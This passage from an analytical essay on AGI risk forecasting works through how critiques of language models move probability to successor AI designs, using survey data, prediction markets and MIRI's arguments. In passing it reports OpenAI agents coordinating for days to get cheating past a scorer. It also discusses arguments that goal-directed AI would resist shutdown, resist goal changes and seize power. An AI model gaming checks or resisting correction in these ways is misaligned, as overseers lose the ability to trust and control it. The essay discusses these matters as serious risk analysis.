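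The 76% is the share of respondents who doubt that current approaches will succeed, so the total-risk formula can't use the remaining 24% as the probability of success. The same survey answers could come from groups with very different average probabilities. If the doubters put the chance of success at 20% on average and everyone else puts it at 70%, the overall average is 0.76 × 0.20 + 0.24 × 0.70, or 32%. With averages of 5% and 60%, it is 18%, and with 35% and 90%, it is 48%.

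Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI (systems with a body, such as robots), so probably only some of the 475 respondents answered the AGI questions. The survey's age is a bigger problem, because the society published it in March 2025, when reasoning models were only a few months old, and some respondents have presumably changed their minds since.

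The survey contains a little information about successors. When AAAI asked for the minimum percentage of symbolic techniques that human-level reasoning would require, 61.8% of respondents said at least half. It's hard to know what "half" means here, so this may be weaker support for the kind of hybrid Marcus favours than it seems. If a language model writes a proof and a small symbolic program checks it, the symbolic part might do 1% of the computing but provide most of the reason to trust the answer.

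Of those who answered the questions on embodied AI, 35%, or about 50 people, agreed that artificial evolution was a promising route to it. Someone could call evolution promising while giving it only a 2% chance of producing the first AGI.

### Forecasting sites

Matthew Barnett posted the question *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* on the forecasting site Metaculus. In a copy of the page from about October 2024, the median of 267 forecasters was 95% and the mean was 84.8%. The mean is lower because a minority gave much lower figures. Using the mean instead of the median makes little difference to the estimate for deep learning, but it triples the chance of some other method, from 5% to about 15%.

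Manifold's market *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* stood at 51% in February 2026. If nobody has built AGI by 2049, the market returns everyone's stakes, so the price is roughly a probability given AGI by then. Combined with the Metaculus median, it leaves 44% for deep learning that doesn't rely on transformers. That figure is very rough, because the two forecasts come from different crowds and were made more than a year apart. Still, 44% is high given how little of the money goes to this kind of AI.

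The traders at 51% may not have expected transformers to fall behind soon, since someone can be nearly certain that a method will lead next year and still be unsure whether it will be the one that reaches AGI. Metaculus forecasters gave transformers a 98% chance of still being the state of the art on most natural language processing benchmarks at the start of 2027, though only 20 people had forecast.

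Neither question measures the language-model route itself. Manifold counts any network that relies mainly on attention, the transformer's mechanism, to let each part of the input influence the others. LeCun's planner could qualify if its world model used attention this way, but a text predictor that relied mainly on a newer mechanism would not, even if developers trained it exactly as they train today's models.

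Betting also introduces a bias. One trader in *Are LLMs capable of reaching AGI?* pointed out that the market would probably pay out sooner if the answer was yes. Traders who think AGI is unlikely to kill them would rather have their winnings early, so they lean towards betting yes. Traders who expect AGI to be fatal have the opposite incentive, since they couldn't spend their winnings. The price therefore depends partly on how traders judge the risk that a forecaster wants to calculate.

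### Waiting for the next breakthrough

Anyone who shifts probability from language models to other routes to AGI also needs to estimate how soon a replacement might appear. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, does this with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the time remaining is about as long as the time already elapsed. Transformers were nine years old and modern deep learning was sixteen, so another advance as big as transformers would take about nine more years, and one as big as deep learning about sixteen.

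His figures follow from one assumption, which is that today is a random moment in the gap between the last advance and the next. There is then a 50% chance that we are in the second half of the gap, with less time ahead than behind. There is a 25% chance that we are in the last quarter, in which case the wait is at most a third of the time already elapsed. That gives three years for the transformer and a little over five for deep learning. In general, if the last advance is *a* years old, the chance of another one within *t* years is

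t / (a + t)

| Within | Advance as big as the transformer (a = 9) | Advance as big as deep learning (a = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 25% | 16% |
| 5 years | 36% | 24% |
| 10 years | 53% | 38% |
| 25 years | 74% | 61% |
| 50 years | 85% | 76% |

Alexander concludes that someone who thinks AGI needs another breakthrough should still give a 25% chance that it comes within three to five years. The rule also leaves a 26% chance that it takes more than 25 years. MTAIR's rate of 9% a year gives the same 25% over three years, but leaves only about a 10% chance that it takes more than 25.

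The result depends heavily on which past advance the forecaster picks. Alexander's list also includes the multi-layer perceptron of 1967, an early network with several layers. A critic who thinks the field went wrong there would use *a* = 59, which gives a 25% chance within about 20 years and only 30% within 25. Someone who thinks AGI needs only another step as big as the reasoning models of 2024 would use *a* = 2 and expect AGI almost immediately. The formula converts a view about what is wrong with language models into a date, but it can't be used to determine which view is right.

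The assumption that we are asking at a random moment is also doubtful. People are asking about the next method now because the last one has been so successful, and they may tend to ask early in each gap between advances. In the extreme case where people only ever ask during the first half of a gap, the next advance as big as the transformer would be at least nine years away.

Alexander considers a different objection, that the easy discoveries have already been made. He answers that fields usually gain researchers as discoveries get harder, which keeps the gaps between advances about the same length. AI has gained researchers unusually fast, and AI systems may soon do some of the research themselves, so he expects the next advance sooner than the rule predicts. For example, suppose research effort has doubled every three years since 2017 and continues to do so, and that a new advance takes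 as much effort as went into the last nine years. The advance would take 2.7 more years. If each discovery needs several times as much effort as the one before, most of that time saving disappears.

To produce AGI, a big advance also has to be the right one, and developers have to scale it up. If scaling took five years (Alexander expects it to be quicker), an advance as big as the transformer would have to arrive within 20 years to produce AGI within 25. The chance of one arriving by then is 69%. If such an advance has a 40% chance of being enough for AGI (a figure invented for illustration), the chance of AGI within 25 years by this route is 28%. With the same 40%, Alexander's 25% chance of such an advance within three years becomes a 10% chance of finding the right idea, before allowing any time for scaling.

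Somebody may already have had the right idea. Byrnes thinks many research programmes have been publishing obscure papers for years or decades, and that nobody hears about them because they don't yet do anything impressive. The clock would then measure the wrong event. A sceptic could answer that an existing idea may still be decades from working, since backpropagation, the method for calculating how to adjust a network's weights, dates from about 1970 and took some 40 years to produce the deep-learning boom.

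One reason to doubt that a much better method remains undiscovered is that it would make so much money that somebody would surely have found it by now. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes concedes that hugely profitable technologies rarely improve suddenly in ways that were possible many years earlier. But he replies that it does happen, and his examples include the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, which needed no new science. That example gives his argument limited support, because far fewer people were working on baseball bats than are now working on AI.

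Alexander also argues, without relying on the clock, that no large company will risk pursuing a new method while language models keep improving with scale. If scaling stops improving them, he expects "a few months of confusion" while the companies try proposals they already have. Progress would then continue from where language models stopped, at about the same speed. If he is right, nearly all the displaced probability should go to successors and very little to "no AGI within the window".

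This is hard to reconcile with his first argument. If companies avoided new methods for as long as scaling worked, the nine years since the transformer included little serious searching, so they are weaker evidence of how long a determined search would take. The second argument also assumes that one of the available proposals works, but companies could spend those few months finding out that none does.

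### What recent models can do

The machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (March 2025) that he had very wide error bars. He wouldn't be surprised if, within three to five years, language models could do most or all economically useful thinking better than human experts, or if they had only become cheaper and somewhat better. Some of the evidence that could distinguish between these outcomes has since come in.

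How much a new ability should change a forecast depends on how likely it was under each view. In January 2026, Leike reported that Claude was writing almost all of his company's research code. Suppose a forecaster had given language models an even chance of reaching AGI, and thought this result was 90% likely if the models were on course for AGI and 60% likely if they would stall later. The odds would move from 1:1 to 3:2, and the probability of reaching AGI would rise to 60%. If the forecaster had instead believed critics who said that models that would stall could never get this far, they might have given the result only a 10% chance in that case. The odds would then become 9:1, and the probability would rise to 90%.

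So critics who made bold predictions have fared worse than those who named a specific missing ability. *The Decoder*'s account of the AAAI report lists several such abilities, including long-term planning, continual learning, and structured memory for past events. The objection about planning looks much weaker after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents spent days cooperating on a scheme to get their cheating past a scorer. The incident doesn't show whether the agents' weights could keep changing with experience, as a person's brain does, because agents can also coordinate through written messages.

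Results on task length have the same limitation. METR measures task length by the time a skilled person needs, and finds the length at which a model fails half the time. That length has grown very quickly. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* thinks this is because each new model makes fewer errors, while any one model's error rate stays fixed during a task. People improve as they go, so a step they fail at first may become easy later.

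Models can complete longer tasks without learning on the job if they make fewer mistakes. A model with a 1% chance at each step of making a mistake that ruins the task has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. If the chance of such a mistake is 0.5%, the model has an even chance of finishing 138 steps. Halving the error rate doubles the length. Someone can therefore accept the whole trend in task length and still believe that language models can't learn continuously.

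But the critic's point is weaker if errors become rare enough. At one fatal mistake per 10,000 steps, a model has an even chance of finishing about 6,900 steps. If each step would take a person a minute, that is nearly three 40-hour weeks of work. A company that needs a two-week project done may not care whether the model learned anything from it. To justify a low probability for this route, the critic has to argue that AGI must be able to do tasks that take much longer, or that require ideas too new to fit in the model's notes, as inventing a new science perhaps would.

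High scores on a single test leave even more room for argument. One Manifold market uses a score of 60% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, as the sign that scaling transformers leads to AGI. A trader objected that people can score 100% and that a system could be good at these puzzles but useless at other work, and suggested renaming the question. The objection is fair, but it would be stronger if the trader had named a better test in advance.

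### How the wording changes the answer

"Scaling up current AI approaches" could mean several things, and two people with identical beliefs could answer the AAAI question in opposite ways. Suppose both have these beliefs about the next 25 years:

| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| Much the same language models, only bigger, become AGI | 0.20 |
| Language models with much more reinforcement learning and weights that keep changing become AGI | 0.40 |
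| Something else becomes AGI first | 0.25 |
| No AGI | 0.15 |

One of them counts the second row as a current approach because companies already use most of the ingredients, so that person adds 0.20 and 0.40 and answers "likely". The other thinks continual learning would be a new approach, counts only the first row, and answers "very unlikely". A survey would record a serious disagreement, although they agree about what will happen.

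Readers of the results face the same problem because news reports describe them differently. The Decoder's headline is about language models, while Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that the vast majority of the society's members said neural networks alone wouldn't be enough. The second claim is broader than a rejection of language models, so it leaves fewer approaches that could replace them.

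People betting on these questions have noticed that some systems would be hard to assign to one route. One trader asked how *Are LLMs capable of reaching AGI?* would resolve if a language model did the planning inside a larger program with hand-coded memory. Another expected that ordinary transformers would never learn efficiently enough, but thought one deep insight might produce something "transformerish" that would. In Manifold's *Will the first robotic AGI be developed using a transformer-like architecture?*, a trader asked what it means for a system to have a transformer "at its core" when it has many parts and none of them is central.

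Clear definitions wouldn't remove every problem. When people divide 100% among a list of categories, they tend to start near an equal split and adjust too little. Psychologists call the result *partition dependence*, because the answers depend on how the list divides up the possibilities. A simple model of it is

stated probability = w / n + (1 − w) × p

where p is what the person would say with no list in front of them, n is the number of categories, and w is the weight of the equal split.

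Suppose w is 0.4 and a forecaster believes that, if AGI arrives, there is a 60% chance the first one will be a language model. On a list with only "language models" and "anything else", the stated figure is 0.4 / 2 + 0.6 × 0.60, or 56%. On a list with language models, hybrids, brain-like learners, non-gradient methods and a catch-all, it falls to 44%. On a list with three kinds of language model and one category for everything else, the three together get 66%.

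If the conditional risk is 0.15 for language models and averages 0.45 for the other routes, the risk given AGI is 25% on the last of these lists and 32% on the five-way list, even though the forecaster's beliefs are the same. People are likely to list many versions of the route they worry about, whether that is language models or the successor, so they can get the answer they expected.

People also tend to give the catch-all too little probability, because they don't think of what isn't on the list. In one experiment, psychologists showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. When the diagram left out several of the main reasons, people should have moved all the probability of those reasons to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it. A forecaster who can't name the method that will replace language models will probably make the same mistake.

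One way to catch it is to estimate the same probability a different way. The invented forecast used earlier had a combined probability of 0.30 for all the routes other than language models. Suppose those routes need an advance as big as the transformer, and the forecaster accepts the 69% chance that one arrives in time to scale up within 25 years. The 0.30 then implies about a 43% chance that such an advance, if it arrives in time, leads to the first AGI. If the forecaster finds 43% too high, they should lower the 0.30, and if they would have said 70%, they should raise it to about 0.48.

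## Which pairs of critique and successor forecast lower the total

Critics of language models disagree about what will replace them. Giving them all the same starting forecast is the easiest way to see how that affects the risk. The forecast used here covers the next 25 years, and its figures and the variations on it are invented.

| Route | Probability | Conditional risk | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
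| Scaled language models | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| Hybrid search-and-learning systems | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.030 |
| Brain-like learners | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| Non-gradient methods and catch-all | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.015 |
| No AGI within the window | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.170 |

If a critique persuades the forecaster that language models have only a 10% chance of producing the first AGI, 0.40 of probability has to move to other routes. As Byrnes points out in a footnote to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), the critic only has to show that language models will improve so slowly that another method reaches AGI first, not that they could never reach it.

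| Where the 0.40 goes | Average risk there | Change | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI within the window | 0 | −0.060 | 0.110 |
| A safer design, judged at 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.040 | 0.130 |
| A close relative of language models | 0.15 | 0 | 0.170 |
| Every other entry, in proportion | 0.19 | +0.016 | 0.186 |
| Hybrids | 0.20 | +0.020 | 0.190 |
| Half to no AGI, half to brain-like learners | 0.25 | +0.040 | 0.210 |
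| Brain-like learners | 0.50 | +0.140 | 0.310 |

The same critique can leave the total anywhere from 0.11 to 0.31, depending on the successor forecast. A forecaster who cuts the language-model figure and scales up the others gets the "in proportion" row. The total still rises in that row, even though two-fifths of the displaced probability goes to "no AGI". Brain-like learners receive only a fifth of it, but this adds 0.04 of risk, two-thirds of what the forecaster removed by cutting the language-model figure.

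### How much has to go to "no AGI"

If the displaced probability goes only to brain-like learners and "no AGI", the total falls only when "no AGI" receives more than 70% of it, the threshold worked out earlier for risks of 0.15 and 0.50. Brain-like learners must therefore receive less than 0.12 of the 0.40.

At exactly 70%, the chance of no AGI in the next 25 years rises from 20% to 48%, but the total risk is still 0.17.

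Estimates of how soon a successor might arrive can easily fall on either side of this line. The earlier calculation from Scott Alexander's waiting-time rule gave a 28% chance that a new method would produce AGI within 25 years, assuming a 40% chance that an advance as big as the transformer would be enough. If the new method is brain-like, the remaining 72% goes to "no AGI" and the total falls by 0.004. With 50% in place of 40%, the total rises by about 0.009.

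### What the critics expect instead

Byrnes belongs near the bottom of the table. He expects the successor to be brain-like AGI, and he thinks 10 or 20 years is more than enough time for researchers to invent, refine and scale up techniques that barely exist today. If he put 80% of the displaced probability on brain-like AGI and the rest on "no AGI", the total would rise by 0.10. His own conditional risks seem to be higher and closer together than those in the table, so using them would make the change smaller.

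In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes complains that other critics stop too early. One example is the writer Venkatesh Rao, who argued that a model trained on internet text won't become a powerful agent but an AI with a robot body might. Byrnes doubts that a literal body is necessary, but he says that if it is, people will obviously build such AIs eventually, and Rao should have asked whether they would be dangerous. As Byrnes describes it, Rao's essay names a successor without estimating its risk or date. Putting the whole 0.40 in the catch-all, at a risk of 0.30, would raise the total by 0.06. If AIs with robot bodies took more than 25 years to arrive, the total would fall by 0.06 instead.

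His other example is Sarah Constantin, who wrote the essay "Why I am not an AI doomer". According to Byrnes, she agrees that AGI is possible, that by default it would kill everyone, and that making an AI value human life is difficult and perhaps impossible. She doubts only that AGI will come soon and through scaling language models. That puts her in the "no AGI" row, but with much higher risks than the table gives. If every kind of AGI had a risk of 0.90, the starting total would be 0.72, and moving 0.40 to "no AGI" would halve it.

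Her critique lowers the total more than any row in the table because she thinks AGI is so dangerous. However, the danger remains after the window ends. Byrnes thinks she should have chosen a different title.

The effect of LeCun's critique is harder to estimate because people disagree about how safe his design would be. Since he expects it to take at least a decade and probably much longer, suppose half the displaced probability goes to "no AGI" and half to his design. If the design's risk is 0.05, which roughly matches his description, the total falls by 0.05. If it counts as an ordinary hybrid, with a risk of 0.20, the total falls by 0.02. If Byrnes is right that nobody knows what to put in its cost module, a risk of 0.50 is more reasonable and the total rises by 0.04. On these assumptions, LeCun's critique lowers the total for anyone who puts the risk from his design below 0.30.

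The system Gary Marcus expects, which combines neural networks and symbols, fits best in the hybrid row. Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* describes this kind of system but gives no date for it. The date matters because hybrids are only slightly riskier than language models in this forecast. If Marcus would put more than a quarter of the displaced probability on "no AGI", his critique lowers the total.

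Some critics expect the successor soon. *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026) still argues that transformers won't become transformative AI, but puts more weight than before on their speeding up the search for something better. It forecasts the successor in 2 to 10 years, with more weight on the early end. A forecaster who agreed would also have to take probability away from "no AGI". If 0.10 from that row were added to the 0.40 and the combined 0.50 went to brain-like learners, the total would rise by 0.19, to 0.36.

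At the other extreme, some people expect no AGI for decades, but their predictions often cover a shorter period. The sceptic who argued with Byrnes in 2025 was confident only about the next seven years, and thought nobody could say how long the next method would take to discover. Almost all the displaced probability therefore goes to "no AGI" over seven years, but the sceptic gave no successor forecast for a 25-year period.

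Some sceptics would never have accepted the starting table. The computer scientist Cal Newport dismisses superintelligence in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, but he could consistently expect AGI, which as defined here only has to match people. Someone who thought AGI itself was a fairy tale would have given language models a probability close to zero from the start, so a critique of language models would barely change that person's total.

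Newport also notes that many impressive AI systems, including those that play games and study proteins, have little to do with language models. Slowing OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore slow only part of AI research. Byrnes agrees about the other research and finds it alarming. He thinks a pause in training models larger than any so far would probably be good if transformative AI comes from language models, and probably counterproductive if it comes from a very different method. He guesses that researchers who can't scale up will put more effort into better algorithms. A pause can therefore move probability from language models to other routes, as a critique can, but it does this by changing which AGI people build and not just what a forecaster believes.

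### Narrow and broad critiques

The claim that language models will never become AGI can cover very little of modern AI or most of it. One commenter on *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* separates three versions. In the first, scaling up today's design will never produce AGI. In the second, a transformer trained to predict text won't become AGI, but one trained on other data or with a different objective might. In the third, a language model built on a transformer won't, but one with another architecture or training process might.

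The people trying to build replacements for language models are split in the same way. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, some think the models' structure means they can never represent the world as people do. Others think the training stops the models from learning as well as people do.

The narrowest critique applies only to autoregressive models, which write one token at a time. A diffusion language model starts with a rough or masked passage and refines many tokens at once. State-space models such as Mamba replace the transformer's attention with a running summary of the text so far, though they usually still write one token at a time. A commenter on *I am worried about near term non LLM AI developments* calls both kinds "sidegrades" at best.

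If one of them did reach AGI, it would probably have learned most of its abilities from human text, as today's models do. A forecaster who classifies systems by the source of their abilities would call it a scaled language model, so the critique would not move any probability to another route. If the forecaster counts it as a separate route, the total changes only if the two routes have different conditional risks. These might differ a little, since a model that did more of its reasoning in hidden states would be harder to read. If that raised the risk from 0.15 to 0.20, moving the whole 0.40 probability to the new route would add 0.02 to the total.

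A critique of all gradient-trained networks affects much more of the table. If it removes four-fifths of the probability from language models, hybrids and brain-like learners, it displaces 0.60 of probability and removes 0.124 of risk. If all the displaced probability goes to "no AGI", the total falls to 0.046, the lowest figure so far. If it is split between "no AGI" and non-gradient methods, which carry a risk of 0.30, the total rises only when non-gradient methods get more than 69% of it. Few people think evolution or symbolic systems are that likely to produce AGI, so a broad critique will usually lower the total.

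This result depends on counting brain-like learners as gradient-trained, and whether they are is unsettled. If the brain uses some other learning rule, the critique doesn't apply to that row, and brain-like learners become an obvious candidate for the displaced probability. The critique then displaces 0.52 of probability and removes 0.084 of risk, but moving about a third of that probability to brain-like learners is enough to restore all the risk. Two people could therefore reject gradient-trained networks with equal confidence and get opposite results because they disagree about neuroscience.

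Breadth also doesn't reliably predict how long the wait will be. Another commenter under Byrnes's essay more or less believes all three of the claims above, yet thinks the missing piece is "not too different" from what companies already use. Byrnes doesn't think it matters much for safety whether the successor is a deep network. He cares whether it learns a model of the world and uses that model to plan for reward.

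The critic's reasons are more informative about timing. Byrnes distinguishes critics who think language models have the wrong design from critics who think developers will run out of data or computing power before they reach AGI. The second kind of critic should also lower the probability of other methods that need huge amounts of data or computing power, which leaves more probability for "no AGI". But a shortage of chips wouldn't stop a brain-like learner that trains on a single graphics card, and might encourage people to look for one.

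### Which inputs reverse the signs

The total falls if the average risk of the successors is below the risk of language models, so the second column of the table of successors also gives each row's break-even point. If the language-model risk were above 0.20 instead of 0.15, moving the probability to hybrids would lower the total. An even split between brain-like learners and "no AGI" would lower it if the language-model risk were above 0.25. Moving all the probability to brain-like learners would lower it only if that risk were above 0.50.

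The language-model risk is therefore the input most likely to change the answer, and the evidence about reinforcement learning gives good reason to doubt the estimate of 0.15. If the risk is 0.30 instead, the starting total is 0.245, and only the row that shifts all the probability to brain-like learners still raises it.

The safer someone thinks language models are, the more their total rises when a critique shifts probability to other routes to AGI. *How hard a problem is alignment* reports that its writer has become less worried over the past five years or so, mainly because of the properties of language models and progress in aligning them. Someone who shared that view might put the risk from language models at 0.05. A convincing critique of the language-model route would then raise their total in nearly every case. Moving 0.40 of probability to hybrids would add 0.06, and splitting it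 evenly between brain-like learners and "no AGI" would add 0.08.

The risk from brain-like learners matters nearly as much. The share that must go to "no AGI" before the total falls is:

| Language-model risk | Brain-like risk 0.20 | Brain-like risk 0.50 | Brain-like risk 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 75% | 90% | 94% |
| 0.15 | 25% | 70% | 83% |
| 0.30 | None | 40% | 67% |
| 0.45 | None | 10% | 50% |

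"None" means that the total falls even if every bit of the displaced probability goes to brain-like learners.

The figure of 0.20 might suit someone who expects developers to build a lot of imitation into the new design. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt imagines training a modified brain-like system on imitation with 10²⁶ operations, about five times the computation used to train GPT-4. If that gave the system human habits, its risk might be close to a language model's. Byrnes's view of imitation would support the figures in the right-hand column.

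The hybrid row is the most fragile, because the risk for hybrids is only 0.05 higher than for language models. Byrnes's argument about goals applies to hybrids nearly as well as to brain-like learners. Anyone who accepts it might raise the risk estimate for hybrids to 0.45, and moving the 0.40 to hybrids would then add 0.12 to the total instead of 0.02. A safer design no longer lowers the total if its risk exceeds 0.15, which could easily happen if its builders didn't follow the proposal.

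Even the "no AGI" row can raise the total instead of lowering it if a forecaster counts what happens after the window. If a brain-like learner with a risk of 0.50 had a 30% chance of eventually arriving, the delayed risk would be 0.15, the same as for language models today. With any higher chance, the delay would raise the total risk unless people used the time to make the successor safer.

### The argument that the route matters little

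The argument so far depends on the conditional risks being different. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, think that losing control is the default result of building any superhuman AI. That is the central claim of their 2025 book, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky is only moderately confident that such an AI will involve language models.

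MIRI's *The Problem* argues that long projects keep running into obstacles, so an AI that can finish them must be good at anticipating obstacles, adapting to them, and keeping going. MIRI thinks this is essentially what it means to pursue a goal, whether or not the AI has anything like human desires.

Stockfish, for example, is a chess program with no language model. Nothing an opponent does will make it play less hard to win, but it will change its tactics at once if they block its plan. An AI with goals in the real world would respond the same way to people who obstructed it. It would have the reasons described earlier to stay switched on and gather resources, and it would also resist being given a different goal.

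MIRI also thinks ChatGPT's apparent lack of goals was connected to its weakness at long tasks, such as writing a series of novels with plenty of foreshadowing. On this view, developers can't make an AI good at long tasks without also giving it the goal-directedness that makes it dangerous. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, planned further ahead than earlier models and was also more tenacious.

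This part of the argument applies to every route, but the next part, which explains why the AI would have the wrong goals, applies to fewer. MIRI says developers "grow" modern systems by training them on behaviour and cannot check which goals the systems learn. That applies to language models, most hybrids, and any brain-like learner whose programmers can't tell which goals it has learned. It applies less clearly to a symbolic system with readable goals. MIRI accepts that there are ways in principle to build AI without these defects, but considers this a long-term hope and not realistic for systems built soon.

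MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively. This is a total, so the table can't use it as a conditional risk. With a 20% chance of no AGI, the total couldn't exceed 80% even if AGI were certain to kill everyone. For a total above 90%, MIRI must be considering a longer period or treating AGI as almost certain to arrive.

Suppose that if MIRI is right, every kind of AGI has a risk of 0.90, including the supposedly safer design. The middle column below is for a forecaster who gives MIRI an even chance of being right and otherwise keeps the original risks.

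| Where the 0.40 goes | Original risks | Even chance that MIRI is right | MIRI is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI within the window | −0.060 | −0.210 | −0.360 |
| A safer design | −0.040 | −0.020 | 0 |
| A close relative of language models | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every other entry, in proportion | +0.016 | −0.064 | −0.144 |
| Hybrids | +0.020 | +0.010 | 0 |
| Half to no AGI, half to brain-like learners | +0.040 | −0.070 | −0.180 |
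| Brain-like learners | +0.140 | +0.070 | 0 |
| Starting total | 0.170 | 0.445 | 0.720 |

If MIRI is right, doubt about language models never raises the total, and lowers it only to the extent that it makes AGI less likely within the window. A forecaster who gives MIRI even a small chance of being right will therefore see some increases in the total become decreases. Spreading the probability in proportion lowers the total if that chance is above 10%, and splitting it evenly between brain-like learners and "no AGI" lowers the total if the chance is above about 18%.

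Critiques of language models look better to a forecaster who expects any AGI to be disastrous, because each bit of probability that moves to "no AGI" lowers the total a lot, and moving the rest to a new kind of machine doesn't raise it. The total moves in the same direction under Nora Belrose's optimism. If developers could control any network they can adjust directly, and every AGI had a risk of 0.01, the starting total would be 0.008. A critique could lower that total by pushing back the expected arrival of AGI, but couldn't raise it.

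### How Byrnes and the optimists answer

Byrnes shares much of MIRI's pessimism but disagrees that all capable systems are dangerous for the same reason. He considers today's language models the counterexample, because they got most of their skill by imitating people.

He also thinks an AI can pursue goals without being single-minded about them. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he distinguishes preferences about how the world ends up from preferences about what happens along the way. The first kind makes an AI both effective and dangerous. He strongly expects a superintelligence to have some preferences of that kind, but thinks it could also care about keeping promises or being a good friend, and use its full intelligence for that too.

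One objection is that a more ruthless AI would win any competition. Byrnes answers that John von Neumann, like everyone else, had preferences about things besides results. An AI as capable as a million sped-up von Neumanns could have such preferences too, and still be powerful enough to stop a ruthless rival from ever appearing.

A commenter raises the harder problem that an AI that objects to committing murder itself might build a successor without the objection, much as someone who hates touching insects is happy for another person to pick them up. Byrnes suggests that the AI could instead want the world to keep some property the whole time. An AI that wanted people to have power only in the end might lock them up, gather power and hand it over later. Wanting them to keep power continuously would rule that out and give the AI a reason to pass the same aim to its successor. He calls this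 a toy example, and developers would still have to get the preference into the system.

Commenters also accuse Byrnes of misreading Yudkowsky, who may never have claimed that a superintelligence would care only about final outcomes. If the commenters are right, the two agree more than Byrnes thinks, because Byrnes already expects the usual kinds of reward function to make a brain-like AGI ruthless.

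Optimists about language models can accept that long tasks require persistence but deny that persistence requires ruthlessness. Many people spend ten years on a project without harming those who get in the way. A model that learned from human writing how to pursue goals might also have learned the limits people usually observe when pursuing them.

Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that an AI that mostly does what people want during training may not do so at all once it is smarter, because small differences can become large ones. He and Yudkowsky compare this with human evolution. MIRI gives the example of sweet and fatty food, which people evolved to like when it was a good sign of nutrition and still like now that they can make junk food.

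Byrnes thinks the comparison with evolution adds a step. Evolution could only shape people's inborn drives, which then shaped what they wanted over a lifetime, whereas programmers will be able to write an AGI's drives directly. Optimists can add that evolution couldn't make early humans care about genetic fitness because they had no concept of it, while a language model already has a concept of what its developers want. Soares could reply that having the concept doesn't make the model care about what they want, and Byrnes says the same about brain-like AGI.

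The evidence doesn't settle how closely ability and danger are linked. The OpenAI agents that spent days in July 2026 trying to get their cheating accepted treated the test's safeguards as obstacles, much as MIRI would predict. But Leike's audits showed that several newer models were more capable and better behaved than their predecessors, so the link isn't fixed, at least while people can still check the work. A review in Lawfare lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how difficult alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system.

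A forecaster who considers MIRI's argument plausible but unproven might give it a 20% chance of being right. That raises the language-model risk in the starting table from 0.15 to 0.30 and the brain-like risk from 0.50 to 0.58. The total then falls if more than about 48% of the displaced probability goes to "no AGI", compared with 70% before.
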